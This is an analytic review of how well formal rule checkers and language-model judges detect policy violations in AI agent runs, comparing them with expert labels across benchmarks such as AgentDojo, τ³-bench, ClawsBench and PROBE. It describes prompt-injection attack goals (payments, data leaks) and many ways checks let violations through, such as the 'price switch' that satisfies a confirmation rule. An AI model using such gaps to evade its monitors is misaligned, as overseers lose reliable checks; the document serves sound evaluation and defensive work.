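Mondl and colleagues' main evidence is the number of runs that the Cedar rules block. In 300 runs where the agent already worked under the earlier team's guardrails, and so could not break those 23 rules, Cedar blocked 167. They attribute these blocks to the Cedar rules' broader coverage. However, the agent tried to write to a record in 86 of the 300 runs, and Cedar blocked 85 of those. A single rule forbidding all writes would have blocked all 86. Many of the blocks may be correct, since the benchmark has no safety policy of its own and an agent that nobody told to ask for confirmation probably won't ask. But the paper reports no human verdicts on the blocked runs,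 so the high block rate could equally reflect broad coverage or excessive strictness.

The policy has a confirmation clause much like the shop's, and the encoding loses its meaning even though the clause counts as covered. The clause requires "explicit confirmation of the exact intended content" of a write. The Cedar rule only reads a yes-or-no flag, which another program sets to "yes" if the agent has restated the patient's record number and date of birth and the user's latest message contains a confirmation. A doctor who confirmed the patient's identity but never saw the dose would satisfy the rule, the same failure as the price switch in the shop example. A second clause, which requires the agent to restate the patient's identity before a write, has its own Cedar rule that reads the same flag. Each rule fired 416 times. Coverage counts these as two encoded clauses, although both rules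 check the same thing.

The event mapping has similar weaknesses. To detect whether a user asked for urgent treatment, the program searches the user's messages for words such as "rush" and "right away". It would presumably also count a message from a doctor who writes that there's no rush as an urgent request.

Mondl and colleagues wrote no Cedar rules for the clauses that require a judgment about language, such as a ban on filling in details the user never gave and a ban on unconfirmed batches of changes. Four of the policy's eight sections have none. Coverage figures don't show how much these omissions matter, because the omitted clauses could account for most of the violations or for none. The shop's experts already name the clause behind every violation, so the shop can find out by counting violations of clauses that have no formula, provided it asks the experts to judge the whole policy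 and not only the encoded part.

### Rules that read only tool calls

Conversation gives the simplest checkers the least usable information. In *Canonical Procedural Actions*, Li, Li and Cheng (2026) had two separate sessions of a language model label the agent's actions in 32 customer-service runs from a successor to τ-bench. A single message could have several labels, such as retrieving an order or presenting product options. One session assigned 499 labels and the other 491.

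Li, Li and Cheng then wrote a program that labels each tool call using only the tool's name, treating repeated lookups as one action. Of the 186 labels it assigned, 185 matched a language model's labels for the same session, a precision of 0.995. These matches covered only about 37% of the model's labels, because the program doesn't label messages. Precision here means the share of the program's labels that the model also assigned, not the share of flagged runs that are violations. Because the reference labels came from a language model, the figures measure agreement with that model rather than accuracy.

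A share of labels also doesn't measure the share of violations. The missing 63% might not matter for a rule about which tools an agent may call, but it is decisive for the confirmation rule, because the agent's question and the customer's answer are both messages.

The program assigns the label "execute authorized mutation" whenever the agent calls a tool that changes the database. It never checks for consent, and Li, Li and Cheng warn that the word "authorized" doesn't mean consent was verified. If a developer treated this label as proof of confirmation, their checker would never find an unconfirmed write.

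Another label covers every request for something the agent needs before making a change, whether that is a missing value, a choice between products or final approval. The two sessions assigned it in the same 72 places, but the label doesn't show whether the agent asked for approval. Hand labels for the shop's formula could have the same defect if the definition of "confirm" were too broad. Both sessions also saw only the first 110 characters of tool results and arguments, so they could have missed the same misquoted price.

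### Well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning

Language models now write many encodings, and their formulas usually look right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing rules for agents. Its starkest figures come from a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o's translations were syntactically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the correct meaning in only 24.8%, according to a program that checked whether each was equivalent to a known correct version. The best model trained specifically for the task got the meaning right in 34.2% of cases.

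Dantas and colleagues give the figures for correct meaning their lowest grade of certainty because the figures come from a single benchmark. GPT-4o is also an old model, and planning problems differ from policies. For temporal logic, several studies found that over 90% of models' formulas were well-formed, but the review found no study with an error rate in meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks. These percentages probably won't carry over to a shop's policy, but the gap between form and meaning is harder to dismiss, because the automatic checks that developers run first detect only errors of form. In the Cedar system, one program tests the rules for syntax errors, mismatches with the tools, contradictions and rules that have no effect. A rule that accepts the price switch can pass all of these tests. A language model checks meaning only in a second step, by comparing the rules with the original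 text.

Comparing B with C is a weaker test than checking equivalence, because a formula can differ in meaning from the sentence and still give the right verdict on every run in the sample. For example, if the shop's agent never makes more than one change per conversation, a customer's yes can't be reused for a later change, so the plain formula's failure to track what the yes was about causes no wrong verdicts. The difference would appear as soon as a new agent handled two requests in one conversation.

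### Several encoders, one text

A gap between B and C could mean that the sentence is hard to express in logic, or that one encoder made a poor choice. Giving the same text to several encoders helps to tell these apart. *ICAIL 2021*, a blog account of a conference on AI and law, describes a talk by Alice Witt about an experiment in which several participants with legal training had two weeks to turn small sections of Australia's Copyright Act into code. Manual and automatic checks on whether they followed the programming language and its conventions made their encodings significantly more alike. The participants still needed legal judgment to resolve ambiguous syntax and provisions whose meaning depended on other parts of the Act or on other texts.

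Comparing the encoders' verdicts is more useful to a shop than comparing their code. The forward-looking and backward-looking versions of the confirmation rule look different but accept the same runs, while two nearly identical formulas can disagree on every waiver. The shop could give a second encoder the written policy, without the first formula, and evaluate both formulas on hand-labelled propositions from the same 150 runs. If the second formula catches the 10 borrowed confirmations, the first encoder missed something that the log could supply and the logic could express. If one formula flags the 20 waivers and the other accepts them, the encoders probably read "explicit" differently, and the policy's owner should decide which reading is intended before anyone calls either formula wrong.

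If both formulas miss the same 10 violations, the reason is less clear. The sentence may be difficult to formalize, or both encoders may have learned the same standard pattern for "confirmation before action" and applied it without considering what the customer had confirmed. Agreement between encoders is weak evidence that an encoding is correct, just as agreement between experts is weak evidence that a verdict is correct when they all ignore the tool results. Shared conventions may weaken this evidence further, since they can make two encodings more similar without making either more faithful to the policy.

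## What comparisons of agent checkers with labelled trajectories have found

The shop's figures are made up, so they don't show how well a real checker is likely to do. The best evidence would come from experts who judge a random sample of an agent's runs against its written policy without seeing the checker's verdicts. A brief literature search in October 2026 found no study that tested a formal policy checker under all of these conditions. Existing comparisons use labels from language models or cases the researchers designed, and some measure only whether the agent completed its task.

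### Hand-written rules on three benchmarks

Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made the comparison closest to the shop's situation. They wrote rules by hand for three benchmarks and evaluated those rules on the agents' recorded tool calls and results. The overall detection rate, mentioned earlier, was 63.6%.

AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Its 19 rules restrict who may receive payments, emails, files and invitations. τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-bench, has one written policy for an airline and another for a shop. Hua and colleagues wrote one rule for each requirement that a program can check from tool calls and their results, which gave 21 rules for the airline and nine for the shop. ClawsBench gives an agent office tasks, such as sharing files, under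 a general policy of ten rules. Hua and colleagues again encoded the ones that a program can check from tool calls.

| Benchmark | Violating runs | Detected | Compliant runs | False violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93%) | 194 | 16 (8%) |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (18%) | 53 | 1 (2%) |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (38%) | 51 | 3 (6%) |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 298 | 20 (6.7%) |

The overall detection rate of 63.6% is not representative of any of the three benchmarks. AgentDojo accounts for 60% of the violating runs and 88% of the detections. On the other two benchmarks combined, the rules caught 52 of 282 violating runs, or 18%.

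AgentDojo's labels also differ from the others in what they measure. The benchmark's own program labels a run as a violation if the attacker's goal succeeded. Typical goals are to have the agent transfer money or send private data to the attacker, so a list of permitted recipients catches most of them almost by definition. The 93% is good evidence that such lists detect this kind of attack. But nobody compared these runs with a written policy, so the labels can miss other violations. In two of the 16 runs counted as false violations, the agent had sent money to a placeholder account or an invitation to an address it had made up. The checker flagged both actions, and a person would probably have agreed.

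τ³-bench is much more like the shop. Its agents have to check whether an order is eligible before cancelling it, and they have to get the customer's confirmation before making changes. Here the rules missed 225 of 274 violating runs. They produced only one false violation, so 49 of 50 flags were correct, but this is less impressive than it sounds because 84% of all the runs contained a violation. With only 53 compliant runs, the true false-violation rate could also be as high as 10%.

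The labels cover the entire policy, including requirements for which there is no rule, so the 18% detection rate combines violations that no rule covers with violations that a rule should have caught. The rate therefore doesn't mean that the 30 rules were badly written. To learn whether its existing rules were accurate, a company would have to count only violations of the clauses it had encoded.

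The checker may also have flagged some runs correctly but for the wrong reason. For the 49 detected runs, Hua and colleagues compared the rule the checker reported with the rules labelled as broken. The reported rule matched at least one labelled rule in 17 of 20 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and 27 of 29 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. If only those 44 runs count as detections, the detection rate falls from 18% to 16%.

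### Recording approvals as data

Hua and colleagues suspected that many violations were invisible because the customer's consent was recorded only in the chat, so they changed the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. On τ³-bench, they gave the agent a tool for requesting permission, and the harness recorded the customer's answer together with the exact call it covered. A new rule required that each write to the database be preceded by an approval of that exact call. This rule is close to the shop's repaired formula, G ∀x (write(x) → P confirm(x)), except that the event mapping no longer depends on interpreting a conversation.

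Detection on τ³-bench rose to 164 of 274 runs, or 60%, and there was still only one false violation. The approval rule found a violation in 136 of those runs. The overall detection rate, which includes the unchanged AgentDojo figures, rose from 63.6% to 79.8%.

Better logging alone didn't produce the increase. The new records were useful only because Hua and colleagues also wrote rules that used them. They also changed three sentences of the policy to tell the agent about the new tools, and labelled violations in this condition against the changed text. An agent that asks for approval in the chat, gets a clear yes and makes the change without using the relevant tool has complied with the original policy, but may have violated the new one, depending on what those three sentences require. Some of the additional detections could therefore be violations only under the new policy.

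ClawsBench improved the log but kept the same rules. The researchers made each simulated service record what it returned for every call and which account had made the call. Detection stayed at three of eight, while false violations rose from three to five.

The improved harness still missed 110 violating runs on τ³-bench. In 81 of them, the violation depended on whether the information the agent gave the customer had come from the customer or a tool. In 17, it depended on whether the agent was allowed to handle the request. Checking either requires a program to understand the conversation, and another structured record is unlikely to help much.

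### What caused the false alarms

Of the 22 false alarms that remained with the updated harness, Hua and colleagues attribute 15, all on AgentDojo, to unstructured information and the other seven to ambiguous policies.

In one of the 15, a user asks the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gives her address in the request. The rule takes its permitted recipients from structured data, such as an address book, so it flags the email. The rule could safely accept addresses that appear in text only if the event mapping established who wrote them, because an attacker's address also arrives as text.

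The cases that Hua and colleagues call ambiguous have more varied causes. In a τ³-bench task, a customer downgrades five reservations from business to economy, which includes fewer free bags. The checker required the agent to charge for the extra bags. The policy doesn't mention bags already on a reservation when its cabin changes, and the benchmark's own solution changes only the cabin. This looks like a false violation, because the encoder added a duty that the policy doesn't contain.

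The read-before-share case on ClawsBench is harder to classify. The policy requires the agent to read a document before sharing it outside the company. A user asks the agent to send a named file to an external colleague, and the agent finds the file by name and shares it without opening it. This is labelled compliant, presumably because the user had already chosen the file. But the rule, as Hua and colleagues describe it, makes no exception for this, so an expert who applied the text could find a violation, as the checker did. The policy's owner must decide this case, as with the waiver in the shop.

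Another of the seven doesn't seem ambiguous. The policy tells the agent to verify before doing anything destructive. An agent archived two small channels after reading their recent messages and looking up their member counts in the channel list. The checker flagged the run because it accepted only one particular request as verification. Hua and colleagues say the agent did verify, so the error is in the event mapping, and a clearer policy wouldn't have prevented it. Of the remaining four, three come from a limit on repeated calls, and one concerns a post to a subpage of a website the user had asked for.

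### How reliable the labels are

The compliance labels for τ³-bench and ClawsBench came from three language models, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, with the majority deciding. To test them, two people independently labelled a random sample of 30 runs from each benchmark and then settled their differences. On ClawsBench, the models matched the people's final labels in 24 of 30 runs. That is 80%, but the agreement consists almost entirely of compliant runs:

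| | People: violation | People: compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models: violation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Models: compliant | 4 | 23 | 27 |
| Total | 5 | 25 | 30 |

The expected chance agreement is (5 × 3 + 25 × 27) / 900 ≈ 77%, so kappa is only (0.80 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or 0.14 when calculated from unrounded figures. A labeller who called every run compliant would have matched the people 25 times, once more than the three models did. The task wasn't easy for the people either, who agreed on 27 of the 30 runs before their discussion, with a kappa of 0.52.

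This makes the ClawsBench rates close to meaningless. If the sample is typical, only about three of the eight runs labelled as violations were real violations, and so were another seven or eight of the 51 labelled compliant. Most of the real violations would then be in the group that Hua and colleagues used to count false alarms. People reviewed two of the five false alarms as part of the sample and judged one to be a real violation.

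The detection rate on τ³-bench is less sensitive to labelling errors. The models' labels matched the people's on 27 of 30 runs there. If a tenth of the 274 violation labels, about 27, are wrong, the real detection rate would be between 9% (if the checker flagged all the mislabelled runs) and 20% (if it flagged none). Either way, the rules missed most violations. The false-violation rate is more sensitive because there are so few compliant runs. That rate would rise from 2% to 10% if just five of the 49 detected runs were compliant.

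The total of 63.6% hardly changes under any of these assumptions, because 60% of the violating runs come from AgentDojo, whose labels don't depend on the language models. But that also makes the total a poor guide to how well the rules would do on customer service.

Thirty runs per benchmark is a small check, and a larger one can have the same weakness. *OpenClawBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs with labels for things that went wrong along the way, reports that its labels match human ones on 280 of 300 runs, or 93%. But people found problems in only 25 of those runs, so calling every run normal would have matched on 275. The paper also reports an audit of 140 runs chosen to include more problems of different kinds. The labels matched the human consensus on 128 of these, while the two human annotators agreed with each other on 118. This result is more convincing, though the labels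 describe anomalies in general and not breaches of a written policy.

Some comparisons use programs to produce the labels. Nagarajan and colleagues, who used a language model to check stored runs, also tested it on 1,980 published τ-bench runs. They labelled these runs with two independently written programs and inspected the runs on which the programs disagreed, which exposed a serious bug in the original program. It used an identifier to match each tool call with its result, but most of the runs reuse the same identifiers, so it paired some completed actions with unrelated results. Correcting this raised the number of violations of a spending rule from 64 to 79, which means the original program had missed about a fifth of them even though the rule was simple. The numbers for five other rules rose by between one and seven.

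Nagarajan and colleagues also excluded two policies because their wording was ambiguous. Excluding them makes sense when a program has to supply the correct answers, but it leaves out the policies on which a checker and an expert are most likely to disagree.

### Violations that the designers did not plan

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) compared formal rules with human labels on every run in the study. Wu and Gong designed 120 office tasks, half of which lead to a violation if the agent does what the user asks. In one, a user asks the agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the files is restricted to human resources and management, but neither its name nor the tool results show this.

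The checker, called Sentinel, has access to the missing facts. It keeps a graph of the company's contacts, documents and projects, with information such as who may see each document. Before an action takes effect, it adds the action to a copy of the graph and tests whether the result breaks any of seven conditions. Five models attempted all 120 tasks, and human reviewers labelled the 600 resulting runs. One run had no checker decision. The other 599 divide as follows:

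| | People: violation | People: compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel blocks | 267 | 5 |
| Sentinel doesn't block | 37 | 290 |

Sentinel has a precision of 98% and a recall of 88%. In at least ten of the 37 violations it missed, it asked for clarification instead of blocking the action. The table counts these requests as passes.

For comparison, Wu and Gong ran a simple filter that checked only visible content, looking for signs such as the word "salary" or sums of money. On the same runs, it caught 122 of 304 violations (40%), with five false alarms. The two programs use different rules, so the log isn't the only difference between them. But no filter can recognise a restricted file if the restriction isn't in the data it reads.

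The human labels were important because agents didn't always behave as the designers had expected. In 14 runs of tasks designed to produce a violation, the agent avoided it. In 18 runs of supposedly safe tasks, it committed one anyway. Wu and Gong report where Sentinel's misses occurred, which makes it possible to separate its results:

- Violations in tasks designed to produce them: 262 of 286 caught (92%)
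- Violations in tasks designed to be safe: 5 of 18 caught (28%)

Eighteen is a small number, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. The same team designed the tasks, the graph and the conditions, so it isn't surprising that Sentinel did best on violations the team had thought of. A company that tests its checker on cases it invented should expect the same flattering result. The labels come from a small pool of reviewers, and the paper doesn't report that they were blind to the checker's decisions.

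The graph was complete by construction, which a real company's records won't be. In a separate test on the designed violations, Wu and Gong removed contacts and documents from the graph at random. Sentinel caught all the violations with the full graph and an average of 52% with half of it removed, with no additional false alarms.

### Scripts that judge whether a task succeeded

The largest set of expert labels covers task success, so it can't measure how well a program detects policy violations. But the scripts that check task success also formally encode a requirement, so their errors are still informative.

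*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) contains 1,302 runs in which agents based on four language models attempted web tasks from five benchmarks. Six researchers who specialize in web agents labelled the runs, using screenshots and the agents' actions and reasoning. A second annotator labelled one model's runs on WebArena, one of the benchmarks, and agreed with the original label 89.3% of the time. Annotators discussed ambiguous runs until they settled on a label.

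The benchmarks' own scripts passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts judged successful. If a failed task is treated as a violation, the scripts' false-violation rate was 44.1%, compared with about 14% for the desktop scripts that Cui and colleagues audited. In one WebArena task, a user asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the script failed it because it accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park".

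Lù and colleagues report precision and recall for success, but their success rates by agent allow an approximate reconstruction of all four cells for the three largest benchmarks:

| | Experts: failure | Experts: success |
|---|---|---|
| Script: failure | 655 | 120 |
| Script: success | 29 | 130 |

On these 934 runs, the scripts caught about 96% of the failures but also rejected about 48% of the successes. The rules that Hua and colleagues wrote for τ³-bench, by contrast, rarely flagged a compliant run but missed most violations.

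Much of this difference probably comes from what each program does when it finds nothing. A success script reports a failure if it can't recognise an expected result, whereas many policy rules pass a run if they don't detect a forbidden action. Missing or unreadable information therefore tends to cause false violations in the scripts and missed violations in those rules. A policy can contain both kinds of rule. The confirmation rule flags a write unless it finds a confirmation, so a mapping that doesn't recognise "go for it" as a confirmation produces false violations, while one that doesn't recognise the write produces missed violations.

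The scripts' errors also changed the ranking of the agents. On WebArena, experts judged GPT-4o successful on 42.3% of tasks and Qwen2.5-VL on 33.3%, while the scripts gave GPT-4o 25.6% and Qwen 29.5%. The scripts underestimated GPT-4o's success rate by about 17 percentage points and Qwen's by about four.

The 55.9% isn't an estimate for the five benchmarks as a whole. For WebArena, Lù and colleagues drew up to eight tasks from each combination of website and checking method, so that rare combinations were well represented. This helps find different kinds of error, but an estimate for the full benchmark would have to weight the results.

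### Clinical measures and patient charts

Medicine has compared computed verdicts with human reading for longer. In the United States, a federal programme paid doctors who reported quality measures from their electronic records. Each measure formalises a clinical standard, such as giving patients with asthma appropriate medication, and software calculates from the records how often doctors met it.

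Gupta's *Not Everything That Can be Counted Counts!* describes a 2013 study by Lisa Kern and colleagues that tested 12 such measures at one health centre. For each measure, they drew a random sample of 150 records from the patients it applied to, 1,154 different patients in all, and compared the program's verdicts with a manual review. The study has both a random sample and a human reading of every record in it, and in this respect it is stronger than any of the agent comparisons.

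The study treats "received the recommended care" as positive. If missing care counts as a violation, the results range as follows:

| | Best measure | Worst measure |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of lapses in care that the program found) | 97% (pneumococcal vaccination) | 62% (cholesterol control in diabetics) |
| False-violation rate (share of properly treated patients it flagged) | 2% (blood sugar testing in diabetics) | 54% (asthma medication) |

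Error rates varied widely across the 12 measures, although all of them used the same records system at the same health centre. The program counted 38% of asthma patients as having received appropriate medication, while the reviewers counted 77%. It therefore flagged a lapse for 62% of patients when only 23% had one, so at most 37% of its flags could have been correct.

Kern, quoted in HealthExec's *Automated reporting capabilities remain elusive*, explains that reviewers can read free text in a record and the program can't. She says a computed measure is valid only if doctors document the care, the documentation is in a form that software can use, and the measure looks at the same fields as a reviewer would. The same problem arose with the hotel email on AgentDojo, where the only evidence of compliance was in a sentence. The asthma measure, like a success script, looks for evidence that something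 happened and reports a lapse when it finds none.

The study used 2008 records from a single health centre, so the percentages themselves won't apply to agents. It tested whether patients had received the care, but not whether the program had correctly identified which patients a measure applied to.

Later measures have done better on data that hospitals store in structured form. *Electronic Clinical Quality Measures of Antibiotic Use in Hospitalized Adults* compares computed treatment times for pneumonia with chart review. The two agreed to within half a day in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on whether the measure covered treatment in hospital, after discharge or both. The criteria for excluding patients were also mostly accurate. The main exception was the definition of a clinically stable patient, which the developers had made less sensitive after expert panels advised making the measure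 easier for hospitals to use.

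## Whether other checks can replace expert verdicts

Most developers don't collect expert verdicts. They compare two formal versions of the policy, run test cases that a language model has written, have someone read the encoding, or ask a language model for the verdicts. The argument for these substitutes has three steps:

1. Expert verdicts cost too much to collect for every rule and every new agent.
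2. Methods that work independently of each other rarely make the same mistake.
3. If two such methods agree, they are therefore probably both right.

Agreement between translators is stronger evidence that a rule is correct when their mistakes are independent. Suppose two translators, human or machine, each get one rule in ten wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% of rules and both wrong on 1%, so at most 1.2% of the rules they agree on (1 in 82) are wrong. If instead half of each translator's mistakes come from sentences that mislead everyone in the same way, almost 6% of the rules they agree on are wrong. The figure is still almost 6% when a third such translator must also agree.

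### Comparing two formal versions

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that creates test tasks for agents from a procedural manual and a list of tools. For each task, a language model writes a set of checks on the agent's tool calls. In a task about ordering a monitor that is in stock, for example, one check forbids the agent from creating a purchase order. Separately, the language model writes a "world model", which lists what must be true before each tool call and what becomes true afterwards. Under the world model, the agent can create a purchase order only if the item is out of stock and the agent has consulted an older ordering portal.

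A solver, a program that searches for cases satisfying a set of formulas, then looks for sequences of calls on which the two versions disagree. Let C mean that a sequence passes all the checks and W that the world model allows it. The solver runs two searches:

- Forward: C ∧ ¬(preconditions in W) ∧ (the rest of W)
- Backward: W ∧ (all checks except c) ∧ ¬c, for each check c in turn

The forward search finds sequences that pass every check even though a tool's precondition was false. If the world model is right, the checks are too weak and would miss violations. The backward search finds sequences that the world model allows but exactly one check rejects. If the world model is right, that check is too strict and would report false violations. But the world model may be wrong instead, and the solver's output doesn't show which is wrong. A language model decides whether to repair the world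 model or the checks, and the search starts again, for up to five rounds.

Suppose the shop logged each confirmation as a tool call with the details of the change. If the checks required only some confirmation before an exchange, while the world model required confirmation for the same lamp, the forward search could return the price switch, in which the customer confirms one lamp and the agent exchanges for another. The search would find this error even if no agent had ever made such an exchange, whereas a sample of trajectories would not contain it. But if the language model had read the policy as "confirmation before exchange" for both the checks and the world model, the two would agree and the search would miss the error.

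Anand and colleagues generated 703 tasks from six manuals, including the three τ²-bench policies, and 297 passed the searches. They inspected all 297 and found none in which the model had made the same mistake in both versions. The true share of such tasks could still be about 1%, assuming that the tasks are independent and that the inspection would have caught every mistake. Neither assumption is certain, because up to four tasks share a world model, and Anand and colleagues were reading their own system's finished output, which makes a plausible mistake easier to accept.

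They did remove 12 of the 297 tasks (about 4%) for other faults that the solver hadn't detected, such as checks that required an exact string as an argument and would flag a compliant agent for wording it differently. The final benchmark has 285 tasks, or 41% of those generated. Losing the rest hardly matters for a benchmark, because its designers can drop any task on which the two versions disagree. But a shop has to keep a rule in its policy even if a language model translates it inconsistently, and the rules that cause such disagreements may well be the difficult ones.

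The searches also cover only sequences of up to 16 calls. Anand and colleagues chose this limit because most of their tasks need only a few steps and the solver is much slower on longer sequences. Real runs can exceed the limit, since one benchmark described earlier averaged about 15 calls per run.

The two versions were generated separately, but they also aren't fully independent, because the same model, GPT-5.4, wrote both from the same passage and judged the conflicts between them. Both versions describe only tool calls, so neither can include a customer's yes in the chat. If the shop's encoding fails because it ignores the conversation, a second version with the same limitation will fail too.

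### Tests written by the encoder

A developer can also test a checker on invented cases with known answers. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works when a language model writes both the checker and the tests. They gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 agent tasks. For each task, the model had to write a program meant to accept every valid solution and reject all others, and it could test drafts on solutions it wrote itself. They then ran the finished programs on 4,993 hidden cases, which included alternative valid solutions, ordinary errors and attempts to cheat.

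If an invalid solution counts as a violation, the programs' recall was between 79% and 96%, depending on the model. But they accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid solutions and explicitly rejected most of the rest. Yin and colleagues could trace the false rejections for nine models, and 88% to 96% of these rejections came from programs that rejected every case for their task, valid or not.

Testing any of these programs on one correct solution would have revealed its fault. Yin and colleagues read the code and working records of 16 faulty programs, all by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to find out why the models' own tests hadn't done so. For eight of them, the model never got a valid solution to pass and submitted the program anyway. One of these eight, written for a shop task involving three office items, identified office items from a list of keywords that lacked "headphones", so it counted only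 two items and rejected all nine valid solutions.

The other eight programs had passed their tests, but those tests contained only solutions that the programs' mistaken conditions allowed. In a task about repairing a plotting library, for example, two programs rejected any change to one folder, although the task permitted such changes. The model's tests changed only files outside that folder. More tests of this kind wouldn't have helped, and neither would tests with invalid solutions, because a program can reject an invalid solution for the wrong reason. Yin and colleagues chose the 16 programs to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is.

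Like other success scripts, these programs err mainly by rejecting what they don't recognise, but an encoder's own tests can also hide missed violations. An encoder who thinks of confirmation as a yes-or-no event would probably test the shop's formula on one exchange with an earlier yes and one without. The formula gives the right verdict on both, but neither the formula nor the tests account for the price switch, because the encoder's idea of confirmation leaves it out.

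*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the tests more independent. Its system turns a user's corrections to a coding agent, such as "clean temporary files before finishing", into lasting rules, some of which get an automatic check. Before using a check, the system generates examples of compliance, violation and situations where the rule doesn't apply. A separate call to a language model labels these examples without seeing the intended labels, and judges whether the check preserves the rule's meaning. The system activates the check only if all the labels match and the check gives the expected result on every example. If the check still fails after three rounds of revision, the system doesn't use it.

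This procedure would have stopped every program that rejects all cases, and the blind labels can reveal that the model got one of its own examples wrong. But the labeller sees only the generated examples, so any other case stays untested. For the same reason, passing ten generated examples is much weaker evidence than finding no errors in ten randomly chosen trajectories, and the earlier formula for the highest plausible error rate doesn't apply.

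The checks seem useful. On one benchmark, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna violated a user's preferences in 50% of rounds when it had the relevant rules only as text, and in 35% with the full system. However, these figures measure the agent's behaviour, which a check can improve even if some of its verdicts are wrong. Zhou and colleagues also had simulated users supply the corrections.

A shop can find gaps in its tests through mutation testing, in which a developer deliberately damages the checker and sees whether any test result changes. If the shop removes the argument x from its repaired formula, G ∀x (write(x) → P confirm(x)), and no result changes, then no test contains a price switch. Yin and colleagues audited their hidden cases this way, and the cases detected all 1,410 damaged versions. However, mutation testing only covers conditions that the checker already contains. A shop that started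 with the plain formula would have no argument to remove, so its tests could pass the audit without including a price switch.

The same audit shows that disagreement between two methods is more informative than agreement. A mismatch means at least one method is wrong, and someone can find out which, whereas Yin and colleagues note that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They compared the label they had intended for each case with the verdict of the original benchmark's program, and investigated every mismatch. As a result, they discarded 45 of 267 tasks because of confirmed faults in the original material, including 35 in which the program had counted skipped tests as passed.

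### Reading the encoding

Someone who knows the policy could also inspect the encoding. Few returns managers can read temporal logic, so developers try to connect the formulas to ordinary prose.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes one such tool, the fidelity report. Like the Amazon system described earlier, the AWS service checks a chatbot's answers, rather than agents' trajectories, against a policy translated into logic. The report splits the policy document into single statements and links each rule to the statements that support it. It also automatically scores, from 0 to 1, how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. AWS designed the report for experts who don't know formal logic.

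A report like this should make missing rules easy to spot. If it lists "the agent must state the details of the change" as a separate statement and no rule cites it, a returns manager will see the gap. A wrong formula is harder to spot. For example, the report would link G (write → P confirm) to the sentence about explicit confirmation, and the link would look correct even though the formula is wrong.

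The service also uses agreement to measure confidence. Several language models translate each question and answer into logic, and the confidence score is the share of models whose translations are equivalent. But all the models have to use the variables that the policy defines. AWS gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service might label the claim valid. The models could all agree, because none of them can express that the note is fake. AWS says the result would probably list the fake note as untranslated, which would warn anyone who reads that part of the result.

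Another check is to translate the formula back into prose. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett had a language model formalize a legal rule, describe the formula in words, and then formalize that description without seeing the original. A solver compared the two formulas. If they differed, a language model identified the faulty step and repaired it, up to three times. The researchers tested this method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, once with Claude Opus 4.6 and once with GPT-5.2. Before any repairs, the formulas matched for 45% to 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. After repairs, they matched for 78% to 86%.

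To test whether matching formulas had also kept the rule's meaning, Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model that judges whether one text follows from another. They counted a rule as "drifted" if this model found the back-translation unrelated to the original or in contradiction with it. The published rates imply these totals for both models and both areas of law after repairs:

| | Drifted | Not drifted | Total |
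|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas differ | 23 | 52 | 75 |
| Formulas match | 57 | 321 | 378 |

Rules whose formulas differed were about twice as likely to have drifted, so the comparison is somewhat informative. But it flagged only 23 of the 80 drifted rules (29%). This figure may understate what the method achieves, since the repairs had already removed many of the differences it found. The drift labels are also unreliable, because a general-purpose model with known weaknesses produced them and no person checked them.

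Amrollahi and colleagues explain how an error can go undetected in the round trip. If the original formula leaves out a condition, so will the description made from it and the new formula made from that description. For example, the shop's G (write → P confirm) might be described as "the agent must get the customer's confirmation before changing the database", which translates back to the same formula.

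A manager who compared this sentence with the policy could notice that it omits the duty to list the details. She would probably not notice that one confirmation covers every later change, because "the customer's confirmation" is as vague as the policy, and she would assume the sensible meaning. A clumsier translation, such as "before any change, the customer must at some point have confirmed something", would help her more.

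Reading an encoding probably works best when the reader has a specific case to check. Yin and colleagues found the unjustified conditions in GPT-6 Astra's programs by reading the code, but they already knew which valid solutions each program had rejected. A manager with only the formula has to think of problem cases herself.

### Language models as judges

A language model that reads the written policy and the whole trajectory does the same job as an expert, so it could detect errors from any source, including the log and the event mapping. Only a comparison with people can show whether its verdicts are good enough, and Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) made one in *PROBE*.

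They trained a language model to play airline customers and provoke a booking agent into breaking its rules. The agent had 20 rules. Ordinary code checked 16 of them, and a language model helped to judge the other four: mention upgrades, suggest a return flight, don't reveal internal pricing, and get explicit confirmation before changing anything. Two of the researchers then labelled 208 instances of these four rules by hand and disagreed on only one. On the other 207, the judge compared with them as follows:

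| | People: violation | People: compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 | 159 |
| Judge: compliant | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| Total | 42 | 165 | 207 |

The judge flagged 77% of the instances, while the people found violations in 20%. The judge's recall was 90%, but its precision was only 24%, and it wrongly flagged 73% of the compliant instances. Its agreement with the people was barely above chance (kappa = 0.08).

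Before this comparison, the researchers had tested the judge only for consistency. When they reran it on the same conversations, it gave the same label over 90% of the time. But a judge that misreads a rule will usually misread it the same way again, so repeated calls to one model provide almost no independent check.

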